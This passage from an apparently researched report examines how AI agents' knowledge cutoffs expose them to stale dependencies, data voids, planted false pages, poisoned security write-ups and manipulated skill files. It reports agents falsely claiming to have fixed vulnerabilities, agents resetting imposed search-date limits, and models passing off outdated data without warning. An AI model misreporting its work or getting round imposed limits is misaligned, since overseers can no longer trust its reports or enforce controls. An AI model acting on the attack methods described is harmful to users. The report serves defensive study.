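| PyPI (Python) | 0% | 0% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0% | 0% |
| Go modules | 10% | 13% |
| Cargo (Rust) | 12% | 8% |
| Maven (Java) | 20% | 63% |
| GitHub Actions | 100% | 100% |
| All | 29% | 39% |

On PyPI, the registry that PinTrace covers, neither agent chose an outdated version. Both usually added packages with a command that looks up the newest release. GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agents wrote versions from memory, such as version 4 of a common plugin when the newest was 7.0.1. On Maven, Opus checked the registry before writing a version in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14.

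These figures measure only how old the versions were. Sharma and colleagues didn't check whether they had known flaws, and some choices were deliberate, such as an old Kotlin release for a project that had to run on Java 7.

Their tool, YUL, checks each version against the registry before the agent can save it, and returns the newest one. In runs where the agent had first written an old version, it ended on the newest release 93% of the time with Opus and 96% with DeepSeek when YUL was used. In 11 runs, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as a possible prompt injection because the message named releases newer than the model's training data. In one of these, its reasoning included the claim that "v7 doesn't exist". It often accepted the correction after checking, but in two runs it kept the old version.

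Evidence from real projects suggests a smaller problem than PinTrace does. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 package changes in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already public flaw 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was available for 87% of the agents' flawed choices. The agents and the people may have been doing different work, so the comparison is only rough. The rates are far below PinTrace's partly because they include packages that have never had a recorded flaw. Agents also seldom add packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that they added one in 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests, though 75% of those additions specified a version.

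An agent may also install a flawed version because someone else's project specifies it. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, asked agents to set up projects that pinned flawed versions of ten popular packages, including *cryptography* 41.0.3. Across nine combinations of model and agent software, the agents installed the flawed version in all 270 runs. Only Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the flaws, and only after installing. A warning at that point is still useful, because a flaw of this kind does nothing until someone exploits it, whereas a malicious package can act during installation.

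In a separate test with one flawed package, an instruction to check versions against known CVEs raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10. A similar instruction failed in PinTrace, where the model had to come up with a safe version itself rather than judge one it was given. A model may recall that a release is flawed without being able to name a better one.

### What a vulnerability scanner adds

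A scanner compares a project's packages with a database of known flaws and recommends upgrades. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps an agent on 307 upgrades in 43 real projects. An upgrade counted as a success only if it removed the flaws and the project still installed, built and passed its earlier tests. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5 with web search, succeeded on 59.6% of the upgrades without the scanner's results and 77.5% with them. It chose a still-vulnerable version 64 times without the results and 13 times with them.

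The researchers work for Snyk, which sells the scanner, and they also used it to judge the results. Databases sometimes disagree about which release fixes a flaw, so part of the gain may come from matching Snyk's answers. Even so, the agent's own reports were unreliable. In 70 of its 124 failures without the scanner, it claimed to have fixed flaws that were still there.

Knowing the safe version isn't always enough, because the upgrade may break the project. Installing Snyk's recommended version, with no agent to repair the code, passed only 46.9% of the time. Even with the scanner, Claude Code passed 88% of smaller upgrades but 61% of major ones, which can include incompatible changes. Major upgrades may often be necessary, since Wang and colleagues found that 95% of the vulnerable versions in PinTrace had no release free of known flaws within the same major version. Only about a quarter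 of fixes in Snyk's customer data need a major upgrade, but each of those fixes repairs a single flaw and may leave others in place.

Always taking the newest release, as YUL requires, is also risky, since it would have led an agent to the hijacked release of *ua-parser-js* in 2021. Some projects wait a few days before accepting an update, which gives others time to discover malware, but Sharma and colleagues object that waiting also prolongs the use of versions with known flaws. An agent with access to release dates and a flaw database could wait by default but upgrade immediately when a new release fixes a serious flaw. An attacker who has hijacked a package could try to get past the delay by describing the malicious release as an urgent security fix, so the agent would need to confirm the flaw from a source that the package's owner doesn't control.

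## New names with little written about them

An agent can check a claim independently only if someone other than the person making it has written about the subject. A company founded last month or a product launched this morning may have only a few web pages about it, and one person may have written them all.

For example, when the office manager asks an agent to install the program from the payroll start-up that opened in October 2026, the outcome depends on how the model interprets the unfamiliar name.

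### How a model handles an unfamiliar name

The model may mistake the new name for one it knows. If the start-up's name resembles that of an established payroll firm, the agent could install the wrong program and send salary records to a company the manager has never dealt with. Grok, xAI's chatbot, made a similar mistake with video when it told users that October 2025 footage shown by the American broadcaster MSNBC was from 2017. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* reports that politicians, including Senator Ted Cruz, then accused MSNBC of lying. Grok gave the right year two days later. However, dating a video is harder than recognising a name, and the cutoff may not have caused the error.

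The model may also treat the new name as a mistake and replace it. For example, a programmer might ask a coding assistant to connect an application to an AI model released last week, and the assistant might replace its name with an older model's. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned this way about a plugin, writing that "v7 doesn't exist". Usually the result is only a worse program or an error message. But if anyone can register the replacement name, an attacker can discover it by questioning the model, as with invented packages.

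If a model treats a name as new, it may guess the missing details from similar cases. Many companies have a .com address, so the model may guess one for a start-up. If the start-up uses another ending and never bought the .com address, an attacker can buy it. Models guess package names, such as "google-protobuf", in a similar way.

Searching is better than any of these, provided the model identifies the name as unfamiliar. But a search may return only the start-up's own site, an entry in a business directory, and whatever an attacker has published.

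### Data voids

Search engines had this problem before chatbots did. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) called a search term a "data void" if there is little or no relevant material for it, or only bad material. Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and boyd worked at Microsoft Research and the research institute Data & Society.

One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page was mostly weather, property and directory pages that websites generate automatically for every town. Because so few people wrote about the place or searched for it, anyone could have reached the first page with some new text and basic search engine optimisation (adjusting a page so that search engines rank it higher). Reaching the first page is usually enough, since users viewed the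 second page for fewer than 3% of Bing queries.

Some voids stay harmless until a news event sends people searching. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town, and then the gunman, to the left-wing movement Antifa. Newsweek's headline attributed the claim to far-right media, but search results cut the headline off before the attribution, so the claim looked like a statement of fact. An agent that reads only the short extracts in search results could be misled in the same way.

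Manipulators can also choose the search term. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd compares this to new brands looking for a unique name so they can control its search results. Manipulators were building up material around new terms and then drawing people towards it. An attacker could do this to an agent by sending an invoice that mentions an invented safety certificate. When the agent looks up the certificate, it finds only the attacker's pages. This requires no access to the victim's systems, unlike planting a false document in a company's files.

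### Why the period after an event favours the attacker

Suppose an attacker publishes *a* false pages about a new name on the first day, while other people publish reliable pages at a rate of *ρ* a day. If an agent relies on one page chosen at random, the chance that it is a false one after *t* days is

*P*(false) = *a* / (*a* + *ρt*).

The table uses *a* = 5 and invented values of *ρ*.

| New name | Reliable pages a day | After an hour | After a day | After 30 days |
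|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous company's new product | 200 | 38% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| A payroll start-up | 0.2 | 99.8% | 96% | 45% |

Search engines usually rank pages using evidence about the site, such as links from other sites and the behaviour of earlier visitors, so a false page may rank far below a genuine one. But this evidence is also scarce when a name is new.

The number of victims also depends on how many agents ask about the name. After a major launch, death, election or disaster, questions peak while reliable pages are still scarce, so an attacker has a few hours to reach many victims. The start-up attracts far fewer questions, but reliable pages about it can remain scarce for months, which suits an attacker targeting a particular customer. When a company changes its name, years of reliable coverage remain under the old name, and at first there is almost none under the new one.

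Attackers can prepare for some of these events, because elections have set dates and companies often announce products weeks before releasing them. Disasters usually come without warning, but Sutherland Springs shows that a few posts in the first hours can be enough.

Chatbots have called real images fake and fake images real during such periods. In March 2026, fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station, and an X user posted footage of it with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv. According to *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, Grok repeated the false location and also called a genuine photo of the fire AI-generated. After a stabbing on a train at Huntingdon, in England, Grok called an AI-generated image a genuine photo, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery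 shows Huntingdon train attack*.

### Chatbots and false claims on the web

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily one person could plant a false claim on a topic with little written about it. He spent 20 minutes writing an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing an invented "2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship". The BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026) reports that within 24 hours Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results, and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

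A model's weights don't absorb a new page within a day, so the chatbots must have found the article by searching. A model with an earlier cutoff also couldn't rule out a 2026 championship from memory. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Germain had little competition, since Google's data on searches for the topic was a flat line. One silly claim doesn't give a success rate, and a false page about a bank would have to compete with thousands of genuine ones.

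The void closed once journalists wrote about the stunt. On 25 February, a reader posted Grok's answer to the same question in a comment on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a blog post about the test. Grok still named Germain as the champion, but called him "self-proclaimed" and explained that he had made up the contest to fool chatbots.

Corrections don't always have this effect. Full Fact (2026) asked AI models about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal quarrels. Several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact wrote about the claims.

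Chatbots rejected most false claims in a test from July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the test, which the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with internet access. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

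NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories, so chatbots may do worse on a claim that is only a few hours old. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are few reliable sources and many questionable ones. He and other researchers also found that fact checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. A fact check written after the cutoff helps only if the model finds it by searching.

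Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, tested whether Russia was flooding the web to influence chatbots or the chatbots were running into data voids. They wrote 13 prompts about claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. In April 2025 they gave each prompt to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to very specific prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered.

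The researchers take this as evidence for data voids. They conclude that users are unlikely to encounter such material normally, since they would have to ask a highly specific question about a poorly covered topic. That is reassuring about political news, but an agent asks this kind of question when it looks for a new company's download page or bank details. The pattern also doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation, because someone who wants to mislead chatbots has good reason to pick a subject that nobody else has covered. The researchers acknowledge that people can create voids artificially.

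NewsGuard's own audits found higher failure rates. In August 2025, ten chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had given the chatbots web access and made them answer more prompts, which made them both more useful and easier to mislead. Failure rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot, according to The Decoder. These audits and the NPR test used different questions and definitions of failure, so comparing their results doesn't show how much chatbots improved in between.

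### Impersonating something new

As with the payroll start-up's download page, an attacker who imitates something new doesn't have to match anything the model remembers.

In the clearest cases involving chatbots, a new claim spread under an imitated, established name. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The story came from a fabricated report that imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24 and included AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice. Euronews (2025) reports that six chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated the story as fact. In the NPR test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video impersonating the magazine.

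False announcements of a new rule or office-holder are difficult for a model to detect because its training data doesn't show what has changed since the cutoff. Models make two kinds of mistake, accepting false changes and missing real ones. Sims reports in *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* that some chatbots still named Francis as pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him. A fraudster posing as the former holder of an office would benefit from that kind of error.

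ChatGPT made the opposite error when the British consumer organisation Which? asked it how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a tax-free savings account, and the allowance had been £20,000 for years, so the model had probably learned the right figure. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI* reports that ChatGPT missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led the user to break the tax rules. A message claiming that the allowance had just risen would be harder to reject, since it would also explain why the model had learned a lower figure.

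| Impersonation | Against people | Against AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| False news report in a real outlet's name | Common | Seen: chatbots repeated such reports |
| Look-alike site for a new product | Common | Possible in principle |
| False successor to a renamed firm, with new bank details | A variant of a common invoice fraud | Possible in principle |
| False notice of a new rule | Common | ChatGPT accepted a wrong limit, but nobody was attacking it |
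| False notice of a new office-holder | Common in payment fraud | Possible in principle |

Even the case in the first row involved chatbots giving wrong answers, not agents making payments or installing software. An attacker could exploit a firm's renaming by registering a domain that resembles the new name, publishing a few pages about the change, and sending the firm's customers an invoice with a new account number. An agent that looked up the new name would find that the renaming was real, and might think this confirmed the account number.

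### Whether people are any better off

People fall for all these tricks too. A bookkeeper who receives the invoice has probably never heard of the new name either, and may search for it and find the same pages. If agents do no worse than the people they replace, data voids are an old problem that has little to do with knowledge cutoffs.

The NPR test partly supports this view. NPR counted a traditional search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot's answer only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above the search results failed more often, though Google's did much better than Bing's. An agent may therefore be safer reading the pages itself than relying on a summary from its search tool.

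Agents also have some advantages over people, such as making checks that a busy bookkeeper might skip. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots had found him a correction that existed only in Turkish. In the test, ChatGPT flagged that figures for a petition in Taiwan seemed to come from Chinese state media.

By December, though, the office manager may have seen the start-up's advertisements, spoken to its sales staff and heard colleagues complain about its software. The model's weights don't change, so it may have to search again in each new session, and an attacker needs to mislead it in only one. Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice from the same few pages, whereas one bookkeeper might telephone the supplier and another might ask the bank.

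An agent may also miss a warning that a person would have seen. Meta AI's answer about the Ukrainian soldiers included a note in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A patient reader could reach that note, but if one model reads the web and passes only a short answer to the model that acts, the short answer may leave it out.

Caulfield recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, which he finds usually gives a better answer. This takes an agent little effort, and it should help when the first search missed a reliable page. But if every page about the new name belongs to the attacker, the second search will return the same pages as the first.

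## Search and retrieval as a remedy

Retrieval means fetching documents at the time of use and placing them in the model's input. It is the usual remedy for outdated knowledge because the model can then read about things its weights don't contain. The process has five steps. The agent decides whether to look something up and writes a query, a search system ranks the results, and the agent reads them and resolves any conflict with what it remembers. If each step goes right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five go right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

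### How much search helps

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of questions that researchers still use to measure the benefit of search. Some questions have answers that never change, others have answers that change within a year or over several years, and some rest on a false assumption. Vu and colleagues sent each question word for word to Google and put the results, with their sources and dates, into the model's prompt. They placed the newest results last, closest to the question, and added a few worked examples.

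GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, answered 28.6% of 500 questions correctly without search results and 75.6% with them. On questions whose answers change within a year, its accuracy rose from 12.0% to 59.2%. The number of results mattered more than their order. GPT-4 scored 61.4% with one result and 77.6% with fifteen, while shuffling the results instead of sorting them by date lowered its accuracy by only 2.4 points.

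In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen newer models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
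| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 15.3% | 17.4% |

These models would probably do better on everyday questions, since 64 of the 144 questions came from a collection whose writers had revised each one until leading models failed it. The reference answers also went out of date quickly. Of the errors Hu and colleagues found in them, 76% were answers that had changed since they were written.

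The search tool matters as well. GPT-5.4 reached 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, but only 41.0% with the search service Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, both worse than with no search. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes two ways search can make results worse. In one case, a model recalled an identifier correctly but used a wrong one that the search returned. In others, the search found nothing and the model gave no answer, though it might have answered correctly from memory.

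Results for coding agents are mixed. Full documentation helped the models tested by Ashik and colleagues write programs that ran. In PinTrace, however, retrieval barely changed which versions the models chose, because the retrieved text described functions but did not mention flaws.

### Deciding whether to look

ChatGPT missed the news of Maduro's capture because it had not searched. Agents make the same mistake in ways that are harder to notice. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests separately whether models can find a change and whether they tend to look for one. It collects deaths and departures from office that happened after the models' cutoffs, and pairs each with a direct and an indirect request. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. The direct request asks whether he is alive, and the indirect one asks for veteran British computer scientists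 who could write the foreword to a new book. The study kept an indirect request only if the model named the person every time with search off, so if the name disappeared with search on, the model had very probably learned of the death.

At high reasoning effort, where the model does more computation before answering, agents got at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths right in nearly every configuration. Accuracy on the indirect requests was lower by a median of 27.5 percentage points at high effort and 40.5 points at low effort. For departures from office, the corresponding gaps were 15.0 and 18.7 points. Models probably check office-holders more readily because office-holders are known to change.

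In 13 of the 15 configurations where the researchers could see every search, more than 75% of the failures involving deaths occurred because the agent never checked whether the person was alive. At low effort, GPT-5.4 ran no search for 58.5% of requests and did far worse than the open models. At high effort, it ran a search for 97.5% of requests and did better than every other model. An agent can still fail after searching, because it can look up who has written about programming languages without checking whether those people are alive.

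Attackers benefit from this because ordinary tasks rarely mention the change that matters. Someone who asks an agent to pay an invoice doesn't ask whether the supplier still owns its old web domain. A developer who tests the agent only with direct questions would wrongly conclude that it stays up to date.

### Searching for the old name

Even when a model searches, it bases its query on what it already believes. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts, and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) builds a test around this reform. One example is Bến Nghé ward in Ho Chi Minh City, whose addresses now belong to Sài Gòn ward. An agent that searches for Bến Nghé will mostly find pages that use the old name, many of them written before the reform, and may take their agreement as confirmation that the name is still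 current.

A model that misjudges the date can also put the wrong year in its search query. Hu and colleagues class this as a fault that occurs before retrieval. A bad query or a missing page contributed to 27.8% of the GPT-5.4 failures they reviewed and 23.1% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro failures.

In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed half or three quarters of the words from the abstracts of well-known scientific papers. They asked agents to fill in the missing words using a Google search that returned only pages from before a chosen date. In one set of runs on papers from 2003, GPT-3.5's score for similarity of meaning ranged from 0.68 to 0.76 as that date changed, while GPT-4o's stayed between 0.91 and 0.94. The better model depended less on the search tool, perhaps because it already knew more about the papers.

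In one run, an agent had to fill in missing text about the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans, using a search that returned only pages from before 2008. It found nothing useful, reasoned that the Denisovans had not yet been discovered by then, and filled in the text from memory. Agents also tended to reset the search date until the researchers forbade it. A company that restricts an agent to pages from before a certain date, for example to exclude recently planted pages, therefore has to enforce the limit outside the model.

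Falling back on memory was the right choice there because the model did know about the Denisovans, but it is a poor choice for questions about recent events. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on commercial work, includes tasks that ask for reports on recent developments in AI. When searches failed, models often used old training data without warning that it might be outdated. One model, asked about a company's Series F funding round, gave figures from its earlier Series D. The software an agent runs in can make it more persistent. On one task, GPT-5.2 scored 0.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which encourages more tool use, and 0.0 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

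### Ranking by relevance and date

Many retrieval systems rank documents with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers. If **q** is the vector of the query and **d** that of a document, the system computes

score = **q** · **d** = *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ

and returns the documents with the highest scores. It calculates the document vectors beforehand and stores them in an index, so that a search takes only a fraction of a second.

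The embedding model has frozen weights too, so it can be out of date even if every document in the index is new. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) gives the example of an embedding model trained on data from 2018, which still placed the query "current US president" close to texts about Donald Trump after Joe Biden took office in 2021. The language model reading the results might have been trained on newer data, but it can't choose a page that the search didn't return.

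The score also contains nothing about time. *TimelyRAG* (2026) points out that a document can be on the right topic although the clause that answers the question was not in force at the time in question. One simple correction is to discount old documents, so that

adjusted score = relevance × 2^(−age / *h*),

where *h* is the age at which a document loses half its weight. Suppose *h* is six months. A genuine page with a relevance of 0.9 that is a year old scores 0.9 × ¼, or about 0.23. An attacker's page with a relevance of only 0.5 and today's date scores 0.5 and ranks above it. If the system takes the date from the page itself, the attacker can choose it.

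An agent that always prefers the newest document will also answer some honest questions wrongly. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) notes that when a law changes, the old rule stays correct for the period it covered. For example, an agent preparing a tax return for last year needs the rules that applied then.

### Indexes that go stale

An index is a copy of documents as they stood on some date, so a company that builds one for its agents has to keep updating it. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) compared snapshots of ten collections of code and documentation from October 2024 and October 2025, using 203 questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. LangChain's main repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, and its share of the documents that helped answer the questions fell from 50.9% to 24.8%.

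By 2025, much of the useful material was in other projects. For one question about loading files, LangChain supplied 91.7% of the relevant documents in 2024. A year later, the relevant documents came from six repositories, with the largest share (34.6%) in the competing toolkit LlamaIndex. Across all ten repositories, the 2025 collection still supported every part of the answer for 202 of the 203 questions. An agent with an up-to-date copy of only the LangChain repository would have missed much of this material. An agent with the 2024 copy would have read thousands of pages that the maintainers had since moved or removed.

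The figure of 202 shows that the old answers from Stack Overflow were still available in newer documents, but not that they were still right. Kuissi and colleagues took the facts that each answer needs from those old answers, then used a language model to check whether newer documents supported them. If the best way to do something has changed since, a document that supports the old answer is itself outdated.

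### Reading results that disagree

Hu and colleagues diagnosed the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by checking whether the search had returned the necessary pages and then rerunning each question. In one run the model received only the necessary pages, and in another it received them mixed with the other results. They attributed a failure to distraction if the model succeeded with the necessary pages alone but failed with the mixture. Problems after retrieval, mostly distraction, contributed to 88.9% of GPT-5.4's failures and all of Gemini's, though a single failure could have several causes.

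They then built fixed sets of pages to see which kinds mislead models most. Some extra pages were outdated, and others answered a slightly different question, such as who holds an American record instead of a world record. They also made false pages by putting a new date on an old page or changing a name in a correct one.

| What the model reads along with the right pages | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
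|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Outdated pages and near misses | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| These and false pages, with web addresses | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| These and false pages, without web addresses | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Models coped fairly well with outdated pages, probably because they could pick the latest date. False pages did much more damage, even though they had web addresses as suspicious as "totally-real-news.info". When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of correct and false pages lowered it by 23.6 points. An attacker who has bought a supplier's abandoned domain would have both a trusted address and a recent date.

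Asking GPT-5.4 mini to judge each page before answering raised its score from 43.1% to 57.6% when the web addresses were visible. Asking it to do so didn't help when the extra pages were merely outdated.

AI search tools also misreport sources and dates, so a person checking an agent's work can't always rely on its citations. In March 2025, the Tow Center gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the AI tools often gave a wrong answer instead of declining, and several invented links or cited copies of articles on other sites. Those copies may lack later corrections, and an attacker can register the domain in an invented link if no one owns it. Newer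 tools may cite more accurately.

### When memory and document disagree

A knowledge conflict arises when a retrieved document contradicts what the model remembers. Phan and Nguyen, summarizing earlier research, report that older question-answering systems relied too much on memory. Large language models accept a coherent document that contradicts their memory, but often rely on memory when they are also given evidence that supports it. A model may even dismiss the document as fiction, as Gemini 3 did with the news articles Karpathy showed it.

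Phan and Nguyen gave models two passages about the same place, one from before the Vietnamese reform and one from after. Small models that lacked information about the reform gave the outdated answer 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 5% for five models that had it. Those five also differed in size or came from other companies, so having the information may not fully explain the difference. Still, it makes sense that a model would follow an outdated passage more often when the passage matches what it learned in training. If so, retrieval is least reliable when a model's training data is out of date, which is also when the model most needs retrieval.

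Even a model that knows about a change may not use that knowledge in its answers. Of 20 models that knew about the reform, 14 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions about old addresses. Adding a date to the question raised this share to as much as 100%. For most models, a date in the question worked better than the same date in the system prompt. Developers usually put the date in the system prompt, so they may get better results by repeating it in the task.

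Notes that an agent keeps between sessions can also become outdated. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes an agent that has stored a user's usual airline and acts on the note after the user has switched, even when the new airline appears in the current conversation.

Neither memory nor the document deserves to win every time. Let *s* be the chance that the remembered fact is still true and *r* the chance that the document is right. If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and their errors are independent, then

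*P*(document right) = *r*(1 − *s*) / [*r*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *r*)].

The table uses *r* = 0.9 and takes *s* from the earlier, invented rates of change, after eighteen months.

| Kind of fact | *s* | Chance that the document is right |
|---|---|---|
| City of a company's head office | 97% | 22% |
| A company's chief executive | 80% | 69% |
| The person who handles a supplier's invoices | 64% | 84% |
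| Latest version of a busy software library | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

A document that disagrees with memory about a head office is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, while one that disagrees about a software version is almost certainly right. But *r* is an average over ordinary documents. If an attacker wrote half the pages an agent finds about a supplier's invoices, and all of those pages are false, *r* falls to 0.45 and the chance that the document is right in the third row falls from 84% to about 32%.

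### How a false document changes what an agent does

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tests how a single false document can affect an agent that investigates security flaws. Such agents retrieve write-ups in which people explain how they exploited a flaw. The researchers wrote plausible write-ups that each contained a false technical claim but no hidden instructions. Each one took them 30 to 60 minutes.

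The agent had a library of 8,651 write-ups, and the tests included eleven capture-the-flag challenges. Agents rejected some false claims, especially when the program's code contradicted them. When no correct write-up was available, the false one changed the agent's plan in every comparison across models, which covered five challenges with Claude and nine each with GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Some agents dismissed a real flaw, and others pursued an attack that could not work.

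The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.6 with false claims about eleven real CVEs. It rejected the claims about three well-documented flaws, including Log4Shell from 2021, but accepted seven of the eight about flaws published after its cutoff. These seven mostly concerned supposed safeguards, such as a "request authenticator" in Oracle's business software. An agent that decides which flaws a company should repair first could be misled this way into leaving a dangerous one open. The eighth claim concerned a flaw in the database program Redis. An earlier Claude model had accepted it, but Opus 4.6 had enough information about how Redis isolates scripts to reject it.

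Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to what an agent can check. An agent can check a claim about the code in front of it against that code, and a claim about familiar software against its memory. Checking a claim about how outside software behaves when it runs may require finding the exact version and testing it, which none of the agents tried. The knowledge cutoff helps the attacker because it leaves the agent without the memory that would have contradicted the claim.

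The conditions favoured the attack because the researchers chose claims that the public description of the flaw couldn't settle and, in some tests, withheld correct write-ups. The experiments therefore show what happens when there is no competing account to the attacker's, as may be the case in the first days after someone publishes a flaw, but not how often agents encounter such documents in practice.

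On five challenges, acceptance fell from 100% to about zero when the agent was told to separate claims it could check from claims it couldn't. In those cases, the agent could rely on the program's code instead. Retrieving several documents also helped when a correct one existed. With neither code nor a correct document, the agent can only say it is unsure or pass the decision to a person.

### Skill files that choose the package

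Developers also supply current information through skill files, which contain standing instructions that a coding agent reads before each task. A skill file might describe a project's conventions and list the libraries to use, which can correct the agent's outdated practices without a search. People share these files in public repositories and marketplaces.

In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered such files so that agents would choose a package the attacker controls. In most tests the target was *awesome_request*, a made-up alternative to the popular *requests*. The researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite part of the skill file and keep the changes that worked best. The table shows how often the package appeared in the models' code or installation commands on one set of programming tasks.

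| Model | Plain recommendation in the file | Optimised file |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 79% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 67% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 61% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 88% | 100% |

The largest model was the easiest to steer, perhaps because it follows instructions best. Rates were lower on Stack Overflow questions, at 62% to 64% for the largest model. Models often corrected a misspelled target, *requets*, to the real name when the file recommended it plainly, but the optimised file largely prevented this.

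These results come from small open models that are now old, and the researchers examined the generated code without installing anything. They also ran the optimisation in a mode that rewarded a file only for making the package appear, however suspicious the file looked. The highest rates may therefore come from files that a careful reader would reject. Checking the package's registration date would also expose many such attacks.

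Unlike a web page, a skill file is something the user has chosen to install and the agent treats as guidance. A malicious skill file can affect every task until someone removes it, while a false write-up has to rank well for a particular query to reach the agent.

### Weighing the two risks

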